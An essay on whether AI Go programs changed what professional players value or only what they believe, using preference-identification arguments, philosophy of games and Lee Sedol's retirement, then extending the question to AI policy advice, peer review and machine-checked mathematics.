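Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. A professional's games are therefore consistent with her wanting to win and being very good at it, wanting to lose and being so bad at it that she keeps choosing winning moves, or wanting nothing and placing stones by rote.

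Armstrong and Mindermann found that the odd descriptions can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate each description. The description of the player who wants to lose is about as complicated as that of the player who wants to win, since putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns one into the other. The description of the player who wants nothing is among the simplest.

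They also gave a poker example in which the odd reading is less far-fetched. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that he holds the unlikely hand. The same call fits opposite goals and opposite judgments of who will win.

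People ordinarily rule out most such readings with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it. We can't get these assumptions from observation alone. For Go, we assume that professionals are trying to win and are good at it, which hardly anyone would dispute. The further assumption that their other values stayed the same after 2017 is more doubtful.

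*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a learner pursues one unchanging reward function and gradually gets better at it, while an observer sees only the learner's actions. How much the observer can learn about the reward function depends on the learner's mistakes. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can find out which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the others. If the learner keeps making mistakes in a regular pattern, choosing slightly worse options slightly less often, the observer can infer those values from how often the learner chooses each option. We can therefore learn more about a player's tastes if she still sometimes plays her second-favourite opening than if she never does.

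### What the win condition adds

Rawat and Rust note that researchers can identify people's beliefs from their choices when the reward is known, as in winning a game of tennis. Go records have an advantage over most records of human choices because the rules define a win and a strong program gives a good estimate of p_A − p_B, so only b is left to find.

Suppose our player has studied A and accepts that it lowers her chance of winning by three percentage points. If she keeps playing it, her style must be worth at least that much to her, and if she gives it up, at most that much. Her choices among many openings with known effects on her chance of winning would narrow the estimate, much as a shopper's purchases at different prices show what she is willing to pay. So strong programs made players' tastes easier to measure.

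But it did so only from 2017 onwards. To detect a *change* in b, we would also need its earlier value, which means knowing what players believed about their openings before any program could evaluate them. A player's own estimate may also differ from the program's. If she knows A thoroughly, she may think, perhaps correctly, that playing it loses her one point rather than three.

The win condition also lets us judge whether the new moves are better than the old ones. By KataGo's estimates they were clearly better, which we wouldn't expect if players' tastes had merely changed at random. This is evidence against most kinds of value change, but not against the kind Kissinger feared, in which players come to care only about winning. Suppose our player had always known that A wins 49% of the time and B wins 50%, and had played A because she loved it. If she stopped loving A, she would switch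 to B, and her chance of winning would rise by one percentage point without her having learned anything.

The timing of the improvement doesn't show whether players' beliefs or values changed either. The comparison with Korean soldiers suggested that players improved when they had access to the programs. We would see that pattern if the programs gave players new information, but also if studying with a program made them care less about style.

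Before 2017, professionals almost never played the most popular of the new corner patterns. If they had known how good it was and avoided it only as a matter of taste, then nearly all of them, more than a thousand people competing for prize money, must have shared that taste. It is much more likely that they didn't know. Their beliefs about moves therefore almost certainly changed, but it is unclear whether they also came to give less weight to style.

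### How variety could shrink while tastes stayed the same

The narrowing of openings looks like better evidence of a change in values. Choi and colleagues took the earlier variety as a sign that players chose patterns to suit their own strategies and preferences, and wrote that players now put the program's numbers above those preferences. Readers could easily take that to mean the preferences had weakened.

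New moves don't necessarily show new values. Suppose everybody believes ten openings to be even, and ten equal groups of players each have a different favourite, which gets the usual bonus of 0.02. Each group plays its favourite, so all ten openings are equally common. Then a program shows that one opening wins 50% of the time and the other nine win 47%. For nine of the groups, the old favourite is now worth 0.49 and the best opening 0.50, so they switch to the opening that the tenth group already plays. The concentration index that Choi and colleagues used would rise from 0.1 to 1, its highest possible value, even though every player still likes her old favourite as much as before.

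On this account, openings used to vary because players saw no reason other than taste to prefer one over another. Choi and colleagues also found that the new patterns leave the two sides more evenly balanced, judged by the winning chances after each move. Players had always wanted standard patterns to be balanced, so this looks like progress towards an old goal.

Some moves could still show whether players' beliefs or values have changed. A player who still cares about style should have personal favourites among openings that the programs rate as equal, unlike one who has stopped caring. Programs also revise their estimates as they improve, and if a new version put opening A back at 50%, our player would return to it if she still liked it. When everyone plays the same opening, we learn little, because we can't tell from the records how much players would have liked to play another.

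### Deference, habit and competition

Players might also have changed their moves without forming any view of their own about them, and without valuing anything differently.

One way players can adopt AI's moves is through deference, following advice because they trust its source, without grasping the reasons for it. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that players train to replicate AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand how the program chose them (article reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2026). Such a player has come to believe that the program picks the best moves, but has perhaps formed no new belief about the opening itself.

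Deference can even make a player appear to have values she lacks. KataGo accepts a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for extra points, so a player who copied it exactly would do the same. An observer might conclude that she had begun to care about her margin of victory, when she was only reproducing a setting that KataGo's author chose.

Deference probably explains more of players' opening moves than their later ones. Players aren't allowed to consult a program during a tournament game, and memorized moves can't account for all of their improvement. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. That is a lot of agreement, but he still chooses a different move most of the time.

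Habit is another possibility. Professionals now train with programs daily, and someone who has drilled opening B several hundred times may play it without considering A at all. Stigler and Becker explained habit as a way to save on the cost of making decisions. They imagined a shopper who looks for the lowest price only now and then and keeps going back to the same seller in between. The best number of purchases per search is approximately

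r = √(2C / (δP))

where C is the cost of a search, P is the price of the item, and δ is the rate at which the last bargain goes out of date. The shopper should rely on habit for longer when searching is expensive and when bargains last.

This fits the way Go openings stayed stable for a long time and then changed suddenly. Before 2017, it took years of play to find out whether a standard pattern was sound, and opinions changed slowly, so players had little reason to recheck the patterns they knew. Programs made checking easy and old knowledge unreliable. Players then formed new habits, which may partly explain why they now use less of their thinking time on standard patterns. A habit can outlast the belief that started it, so a player may keep choosing B for a while after she stops thinking it is best. That would look like a new liking for B, but it would disappear once she thought about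 the choice.

Competition may also have forced players to copy AI. The MIT Technology Review article called it essentially impossible to compete professionally without AI. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* reports that Mok Jin-seok, head coach of the South Korean national team, said today's players must "accept AI and make it their own".

The style bonus can show what this does to players who still care about style. Suppose each of two players can keep her own style, worth 0.02 to her, or copy the program, which gains her three percentage points against an opponent who doesn't copy. The table gives the result for one of them:

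| | Opponent keeps own style | Opponent copies |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her own style | 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 | 0.47 + 0.02 = 0.49 |
| She copies | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Copying is better for her whatever her opponent does, and the same is true for her opponent. So they both copy and each gets 0.50, although each would get 0.52 if both kept their own styles. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A whole profession could lose its variety this way even if every member wanted it back, and the moves would look the same as if nobody cared about variety.

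Competition might also explain why the strongest players converged most, if they have the most to lose from a small disadvantage. Choi and colleagues attributed this to skill, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

### Could the records have shown a change of values?

Tournament records are poor evidence of whether players have stopped caring about winning. Choi and colleagues included only full-time professionals, the best of whom earn more than $100,000 in prize money. A professional who no longer values winning for its own sake will still try to win because she needs the income. If her values have changed, we would expect to see it in the games she plays for fun, or in whether she still plays for fun at all.

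A player who loses all interest in the game may quit and drop out of the data. Suppose that 20 of 100 professionals lose interest because of AI and retire. The later records contain only the other 80, who are all as keen as before, so a researcher who studied their moves would find no loss of interest among professionals.

Players leaving the game can also make it look as if values have changed. Suppose that all 100 players like opening A's style, but half value it as much as two percentage points of win probability and half as much as five. When they learn that A lowers their chance of winning by three points, the first 50 switch and the other 50 keep playing it. Those who keep it lose slightly more often. If 25 of them eventually quit, A's share falls from one half to one third, which looks like a weaker taste for style even though no player's taste has changed. Shin and colleagues reduced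 this problem in their study of move quality by comparing players with their own earlier years, but nobody can know what moves the retired players would have made.

How much, then, should the recorded moves affect our opinion? Take two hypotheses. According to B, AI changed only what players believe about moves. According to V, it changed those beliefs and also made style count for less against winning. Let E be the evidence that professionals moved towards the programs' openings. Bayes' rule tells us how to update the odds:

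odds of V after E = odds of V before E × P(E | V) / P(E | B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts by giving V a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Both hypotheses predict the shift towards the programs' openings, so say each gives it a probability of 90%. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds remain 1 to 4. They would still be 1 to 4 after another million openings that both hypotheses predict equally well.

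A modest study of casual games would be more useful here than the whole archive of tournament openings. Suppose it looked at games with no money at stake and found that players no longer had personal favourites, even among openings that the programs rate as equal. If that finding had a probability of 60% under V and 20% under B, the ratio would be 3. The odds of V would rise to 3 to 4, and its probability would rise from 20% to about 43%.

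Even these likelihoods depend on assumptions about the players. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of someone's behaviour, given what they want, is undefined until we say how likely they are to pursue it in each possible way. The 90% figure assumes that professionals generally play the moves they think will win. That is safe to assume at a tournament, but it applies under both hypotheses, so we can't use the tournament records to tell which is true.

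## Did AI change what players want from the game?

The rules of Go determine who wins, but players can care about winning a great deal, hardly at all, or only until the game is over. Philosophers of games treat this last kind of caring as one of the main reasons people play.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". C. Thi Nguyen's *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a marathon runner, who tries to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there because she doesn't care about being at that spot. Suits argued that people playing a game take up the end for the sake of the means they must use to reach it, whereas in ordinary work they choose the means for the sake of the end.

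On this account, a professional who secretly consulted KataGo during a tournament game would be like a marathon runner who took a taxi. Each would have a better chance of winning, but the rules forbid both. People still run marathons even though they have long had faster ways to cover 42 kilometres. So if Suits was right about what players want, a machine that wins more easily gives them no reason to stop playing.

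Some players want something else. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which a person wants the win, from striving play, in which she takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Either kind of player may have a further purpose:

| | For its own sake | For something further |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement play | A competitor who simply wants to win | A poker professional who wants the money |
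| Striving play | A climber who loves the feeling of a hard climb | A runner who wants to stay healthy |

Many people play both for the struggle and to win. A striving player also has to try to win, or there is no struggle to enjoy. Nguyen's example is Twister, in which players twist themselves into awkward positions on a mat while trying to keep their balance. The funniest part is when everyone falls over, but only if they were trying to stay up. So a striving player and an achievement player may behave identically during the game.

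Players who want different things from a game can make different choices away from it. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and he imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. If he wanted to win as often as possible, he should accept, but he might sensibly refuse because the lessons would make their matches uneven.

Anyone can take free lessons from KataGo. A professional's decision to take them is little evidence of her motives, since her opponents take them too and she has a living to earn. An amateur who plays the same friend every week is freer to refuse. If many amateurs used to turn down lessons that would spoil their games and now accept them, that would be some evidence that they had shifted from valuing the struggle towards valuing achievement, though they might simply find a program more convenient than a teacher.

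### When a number takes over

Normally a player can drop the goal of winning when the game ends. In later work, Nguyen described how a simple goal can become permanent, and called the process value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate her decisions.

In one of his examples, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier, then starts choosing whatever adds steps, even when a swim would do her more good. People join Twitter to talk to one another and end up writing for likes. Law school applicants once asked which school suited the kind of lawyer they hoped to be. After a magazine began ranking the schools, many tried to get into the highest-ranked one they could.

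Nguyen argues that people give in to such numbers because clear goals are pleasant. Games offer that pleasure safely because the goal ends with the game, whereas a step counter has no end point. A number that institutions can compare across thousands of people must leave out whatever differs from one person to the next. A person who adopts it as her own goal has stopped working out what matters in her life.

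People may follow a number just because it gives them useful information, so following one is not enough to show value capture. Suppose the walker's tracker runs out of battery halfway round the park. If she wants exercise and fresh air, the rest of the walk is worth as much to her as before. If she goes home because the steps won't count, the step count has replaced the values it was supposed to help her pursue.

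Kissinger feared that winning would crowd out the other purposes of Go. This resembles value capture, with winning as the simple measure, though players had wins, ranks and prizes to pursue long before AlphaGo. The programs added a score for every move, which makes a different kind of capture possible, in which players pursue the program's scores.

### Has matching the program become a goal?

There are signs that people admire playing like a program. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces Michelle Kim's MIT Technology Review article, which reports that Shin Jin-seo is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because his moves are so close to a program's. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that players matched the program on 28.5% of their moves on average, well below Shin's 37.5%. Players could easily start to treat a figure like that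 as a target.

Shin doesn't seem to treat it as one. He told Michelle Kim that he constantly thinks about why the program chose a move. In August 2026, the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed Nate Morse, an American Go teacher. Morse said Shin sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendation as an error when he comments on his own championship games. Morse also thought top players no longer apply most of what they learn from AI when they play one another.

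Shin's match against KataGo in July 2026 is a better test, because he could win without playing the moves the program rated highest. In the last game he gave up about seven points of his starting lead and still won comfortably. Morse thought Shin generally gave up points on purpose, to reach simpler positions that he was less likely to misjudge. Those moves would lower any score based on the program's evaluations. A player who wanted the score for its own sake would have kept the points and accepted more risk of losing.

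Amateurs may be more vulnerable to AI changing what they want from the game. In Morse's experience, the biggest change among weaker players is that they now believe every position has a right answer. When he was learning, he would review a lost game, guess what had gone wrong and try something different next time. Now a player can look up the program's move without guessing first. He told Lantz that people who treat Go as an answer sheet become frustrated when they can't find the answers.

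That is mostly a change in belief and in how people study, and it becomes value capture only if the marks start to matter for their own sake. Chess websites already show players an accuracy percentage after each game, based on how their moves compare with an engine's. A player who is annoyed by a low score after a win may only want to improve. If she would rather have lost with a higher score, the score has become her goal. We can't tell from Morse's remarks how many players, if any, feel that way.

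He also said that cheating with AI is very common in online Go. Someone who cheats in a game with no prize gets the win or the rating without the struggle, so cheaters aren't striving players in Nguyen's sense. But programs made cheating much easier, so people who had always cared more about their rating than about the struggle could act on that preference for the first time. A rise in cheating therefore doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

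### Why did Lee Sedol retire?

In November 2019, Lee Sedol resigned from the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea. He was 36 and had been a professional for 24 years. He told the Yonhap news agency that he would not be at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

This sounds like a change in what Lee believed he could achieve, with no change in what he wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he valued being the strongest player in the world at 100 and a year of hard training at −20. If he thought he had a 50% chance of becoming the strongest, the training was worth 50 − 20 = 30 to him. Once he believed he had no chance, it was worth −20, so he would stop training even though he wanted to be the strongest as much as before.

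Until 2016 the best human Go player was also the best player of any kind, so nobody who wanted to be the best had to choose between the two. After AlphaGo made them different goals, Lee found that being the best human was not enough for him. Shin Jin-seo still finds plenty to play for. "AI gives me a reason to keep improving," he told Michelle Kim. The two men may have wanted different things all along, with no way for anyone to notice before AlphaGo.

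AI was not the only reason Lee gave for retiring. According to Futurism, he had left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* reported that he had hinted at retirement in March 2019, after losing to Ke Jie, a human player. Kim's *Lee Sedol* reported that he said on television in June 2020 that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, a weaker claim than headlines attributed to him.

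Later Lee spoke less about rank. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he told the New York Times in *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (Wakabayashi and Young, 2024). He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is not art. He explained more fully in an August 2026 interview with the South Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다* (연, 2026). He had expected to guide and inspire other players by advancing the techniques of Go. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he could not do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him.

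People can lose pleasure in something because their values change or because the thing itself changes. A man who swims in a lake every morning because it is quiet may stop when a marina opens, even though he loves quiet as much as he did before. Lee's loss, as he described it, was much like the swimmer's, because he wanted to discover things and a machine had discovered them first.

Nguyen's account of why striving is enjoyable supports this reading. A spectator can admire an elegant solution, but only the player experiences coming up with it and finding that her abilities are just enough to solve the problem. A player who recalls a move she learned from KataGo has the solution without that experience.

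Still, programs haven't taken all the discovery out of Go. As Michelle Kim reported, the middle of the game has too many variations to memorize, so players have to rely on their own judgment. Lee could have kept making discoveries there. But he was known for provocative openings, and players now memorize the opening most, so he may have lost more than a player with other strengths.

His later work and comments also suggest that he kept his values. He has designed board games, and he told Michelle Kim that he is looking for a new field he can "enjoy and excel at". He still talks about every Go player's dream of playing a masterpiece, and wonders whether AI could help someone do it. His complaint that Go has stopped being an art implies that he still thinks it should be one.

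A third possibility is that neither the game nor Lee's values changed in the way he now describes. In 2019 he talked about rank, money and access to leagues, and he may also have been tired of losing. He gave the account about enjoyment nearly five years after he retired, and people looking back can easily settle on the explanation that makes the best story.

In September 2026 Lee was more hopeful about the game. He said that after years of studying AI, players understand it much better and have begun to play a human kind of Go again (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). If he is right, some of what he mourned was a passing stage in which professionals copied moves they did not yet understand. Returning to competition then would have been good evidence that he had wanted the same thing throughout. But he was 43 and compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between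 heaven and earth, so we can't infer much from his staying away.

### What players' words can show

Other players' statements are easier to explain by new beliefs or new circumstances than by new values. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, described a change in belief when she told Michelle Kim that the intuition she had built up over the years "turned out to be wrong". Ke Jie complained in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was tiring and painful. He evidently still liked variety, but there was less of it.

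A remark by Shin is harder to interpret. He told Michelle Kim that his games can tell a story no machine could tell. Before 2016, nobody had much reason to value a game for being human, because all strong play was human. Players may always have cared about this without needing to say so, or they may have formed a new value because machines had become the strongest players. If the value is new, AI has changed what players value in roughly the opposite way from what Kissinger feared, by giving them a reason to play that has nothing to do with playing like a machine.

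Players may not know their own motives well enough to tell whether AI changed what they want from the game. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, Camp (2023) replied to Nguyen that people don't separate a game from the rest of their lives as neatly as he supposes. They worry about what their opponents will think of them afterwards, and they slip unintentionally from striving play (playing for the struggle) into achievement play (playing for the win). Camp quotes the philosopher Kendall Walton, who thought that whether someone is only pretending to care about winning "may not be evident even to the pretender herself". Players' accounts of how their motives changed over ten years therefore deserve caution, since they may not be able to tell why winning matters to them even during a game.

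The occasion also matters when interpreting Lee's remarks. In *8 years later*, a post for Google's company blog, Lee (2024) wrote that Go had become even more popular in Korea and that students could learn far more by studying AI's games. The post includes a photograph of a friendly note he signed for Google Korea on 19 March 2024. In an interview with Google Korea that same day, he compared learning from AI to looking at the answer sheet, according to Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. The two views are consistent, since an answer sheet does help people learn, but someone who read only the blog post would get a very different idea of how he felt than someone who read only the interview.

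Relying on complaints is also a problem because a player who has completely lost an old value won't miss it. A young professional who had come to care only about matching KataGo would probably say that she is happy and that Go is better than ever. A player whose values had not changed, and who simply enjoyed having a better teacher, would probably say the same. The complaints come from people like Lee, who still hold the old values.

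A profession's values could change even if no player's did. If 100 professionals all love invention, and each year five of them retire and are replaced by players who learned from a program and care only about accuracy, then after ten years half the profession would care only about accuracy. Interviews with Lee Sedol's generation would miss this kind of change. To detect it, researchers would need to compare players who learned Go before 2017 with players who learned it afterwards, at the same age and level, by asking what they enjoy and watching what they play for fun.

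### The people who gained

Lee told the New York Times that AI may be changing what humans value. People used to be in awe of creativity and originality, he said, but "a lot of that has disappeared". The Decoder called this view anecdotal and noted that the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen are more measured about engines, though they have no chance against them either.

Go fans don't seem to fit Lee's description. The commentator Park Jeong-sang told Michelle Kim that games between programs are not much fun to watch, because they are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Fans prefer human games, which have mistakes and comebacks, and are delighted when a player tries something unusual. If fans had come to value only the quality of the moves, they would watch the programs. This is evidence about spectators rather than players, but professionals depend on spectators,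 so they have some reason to keep playing the kind of games spectators like.

AI has also let more people take part in serious competition. Strong players used to learn mainly by studying and playing with other strong players, mostly men, in circles that women found hard to enter. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that women can now get that training from AI. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Kim Chae-young said the top men had seemed invincible until she analyzed their games with a program and saw that they made mistakes, which broke a psychological barrier.

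This evidence comes from a few careers and one professor's explanation, so we can't tell how much of the progress was due to AI. It does show that the same program can greatly affect two people's reasons for playing, in opposite ways, without either having to acquire a new value. Lee learned from it that he could never be the strongest, while Kim Chae-young learned that the people above her were beatable.

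Programs can also make striving play easier to arrange. Nguyen's ideal is a challenge that just matches a player's abilities, and a weak player may have trouble finding an opponent who provides one. When Morse practises against KataGo, he gives himself a 35-point head start and then plays a normal game. Shin's match used the same principle at a much higher level. According to Morse, the sponsors hope to hold the match every year and to make KataGo's settings tougher if the human keeps winning.

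### Changing the rules

A handicap is a small change to the rules, and players can make larger ones. If a community came to want something new from its game, we might expect it to change the rules, including the win condition.

Go players have changed the rules several times to offset Black's advantage from moving first. In early Go, White received no points for moving second, so players took turns playing Black. Later they introduced komi, points given to White as compensation. Morse recalled that komi was about 3½ points at first and that players have since raised it to around 7½. Japanese professionals raised it from 5½ to 6½ in the early 2000s, well before AlphaGo, because Black was still winning too often.

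That extra point changed who wins some games. If Black finishes six points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 5½ and loses with a komi of 6½. But the purpose of komi was still to give both sides an equal chance. Players had learned that the first move was worth more than they thought. If they now use KataGo to find the fairest komi, they will be using a better forecast for the same purpose. A game's win condition and its players' values can therefore each change without the other changing.

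Chess players have considered more drastic changes. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced what is now called Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks. There are four possible squares for each bishop, then six for the queen, then ten ways to place the two knights on the five squares left over. The king and rooks fit into the last three squares in only one way, so the number of starting positions is

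4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

Fischer wanted to make memorized openings useless so that players would have to think from the first move. He proposed this a year before IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, so superhuman engines can't have created the wish. But they gave players more reason to act on it, because anyone can now prepare long sequences of moves at home with a nearly faultless engine.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik (2020) used such a program to look for alternatives. Vladimir Kramnik is another former world champion. The team chose nine variants that each change one rule of chess. One variant bans castling, a move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. Others let pawns move sideways, let players capture their own pieces, or make stalemate a win for the side that forces it instead of a draw. AlphaZero learned each variant from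 scratch by playing itself, and the researchers studied the results to see what strong human play might look like, which a community would ordinarily need years of experience with a new rule to find out.

The team was responding to the huge body of opening theory, the many draws between professionals, and games that end before either player has to go beyond the moves they prepared at home. These complaints are old. In the 1920s the world champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that masters would soon draw too many games, and proposed a larger board with extra pieces. People who want to change chess today seem to want fresh problems and decisive games, as he did.

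Players might still be giving those things more weight than before, compared with tradition. But engines also increased what players have to give up to keep tradition. Suppose a player has always been willing to drop castling if keeping it meant that most of her games were decided by home preparation. She kept castling before engines because she didn't face that choice, and she would drop it now even though her weights are the same. To show that the weights changed, we would need to know how much home preparation players would have put up with in 1990.

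A program could also influence the choice of rules less obviously, by making some qualities easier to measure than others. The researchers used AlphaZero's games to count how often each variant ended in a draw, and a community choosing between variants might be tempted to pick the one with the fewest draws. Kramnik couldn't judge which variants were beautiful from those counts, so he had to look at the games.

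## Does the inference hold where people dispute the objective?

When professional Go players changed their openings after 2017, they had almost certainly learned something about which moves win. That explanation is plausible because of particular features of Go that many of the questions people bring to AI lack. If a minister drops a housing plan after consulting an AI system, she may have learned something about housing, but the system may also have changed what she wants.

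Go players agree on the win condition, and advice can't alter it. A game also ends within hours or days, and anyone who can count can check the result.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) recounts his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. Someone who predicts rain for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether she was right. *Kind and Wicked* (2024) gives board games as another example and adds that a kind environment needn't be easy.

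Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between them, and his predictions were usually right because he was infecting the patients. Nobody disputed the goal of reducing typhoid, but the doctor learned the wrong lesson because his examinations caused the cases that seemed to confirm his skill. So people can agree on an objective and still get misleading feedback.

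Go also gives players poorer feedback than it seems to. A game has one result and a hundred or more moves, so the result is weak evidence about any one move. By the usual statistical standard, a player would need about 2,200 games to have a four-in-five chance of telling an opening that wins 47% of the time from one that wins 50%. Programs improved the feedback by estimating the effect of each move immediately. Those estimates come from the program giving the advice, which would be worrying if players couldn't test it independently, but they can play against it and count the score.

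### What a policy does and what it is worth

Suppose a minister must choose between two housing plans. Plan A would build 10,000 homes on 500 hectares of farmland, and plan B would build 6,000 homes on 100 hectares. She counts one point for every thousand homes and subtracts c points for every hundred hectares lost:

worth of A = 10 − 5c

worth of B = 6 − c

At first her c is 0.8, so A is worth 6.0 and B 5.2, and she favours A. Then she consults an AI system and switches to B. Perhaps it convinced her that A would produce only 9,000 homes, which lowers A to 5.0. Or perhaps it talked to her about the countryside until her c rose to 1.1, which makes A worth 4.5 and B 4.9. As with the Go openings, we can't tell from her choice alone which happened.

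If the minister builds A after all, someone can check her forecast by counting the homes. But no count of homes or hectares will show that 1.1 is a better value than 0.8 for the weight c, and a colleague from a farming district may have thought all along that it should be 1.5. The explanation from Go therefore applies where the minister changed her forecast, but not to a change in c, because the two ministers have no agreed objective that would settle what c should be.

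Even the forecasts come from a fairly wicked environment, because the homes take years to build, interest rates change in the meantime, and the government builds only one of the plans, so nobody sees what the other would have done. A forecast can also hide a weight. If the system estimates homes and hectares but leaves out changes in the rents of people already living nearby, it in effect gives those rents zero weight. The minister could protect herself a little by writing down her c, and the list of effects she cares about, before she asks for advice.

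That assumes the minister has a single value of c to write down. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common scale. One alternative they list is to represent what someone wants by a range instead of a single number. If the minister's c is a range from 0.7 to 1.2, she has no settled preference between the plans, because A is better when c is below 1 and B is better when it is above. A system that leads her to settle on 1.1 has then decided that she picks B, even though it hasn't overturned any weight she had.

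### Whether a result is correct and whether it matters

Scientists can agree that a result is correct and still disagree about whether it was worth seeking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. They first judged whether each criticism was correct, and rated its significance only if they found that it was. A correct criticism could still be rated too minor to belong in the review.

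Reviewers' overall verdicts on the same paper vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where two committees separately reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The decision to accept a paper depends on both its correctness and its importance, so these results don't show how much of the disagreement was about importance.

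Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the issues they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This resembles the narrowing of openings in Go. If scientists came to rely on AI reviews, their ideas about what is wrong with a paper might converge too, whether or not those ideas were the best ones.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a computer can settle whether a proof is correct and leave the question of its worth untouched.

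### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it by working with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the proof. For correctness, this case meets the conditions at least as well as Go does, because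 mathematicians had fixed the target in advance, the check didn't depend on Claude's confidence, and the answer came within a day.

Some AI mathematics is harder to check. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. The results also covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list that reflects AI systems' judgments of importance, which Lean can't check.

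People began arguing almost at once about what the Riemann proof is worth. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede stress that proofs have traditionally contained ideas that mathematicians can grasp and pass on. They think the large number of machine-written proofs may lead the field to reconsider what it wants from a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge without reservation and looked forward to work explaining the new ideas. Both groups want that explanation but disagree about how much has been achieved without it.

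The mathematician Terence Tao had anticipated the dispute. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, lists several goals of mathematics, among them solving problems, building theories, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together. Solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique, which students then learned and others applied elsewhere. A mathematician who cared only about theorems and one who cared only about understanding could therefore admire the same papers for decades without discovering that they disagreed. Tao expects the goals to stop advancing together, because AI can advance one of them very quickly without advancing the others. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

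Have mathematicians changed their values, or only found out what they were? The wish for understanding is older than AI. Tao and Bessis (2026, *The fall of the theorem economy*) both quote the mathematician William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that the field should measure itself by whether it helps people think more clearly. But mathematicians now have a motive to care more about explanation, since it is among the work still left to them. In a post quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he doesn't expect mathematics to need him for a proof ever again. Someone in his position might come to value understanding more than he used to and sincerely believe he had always valued it that much.

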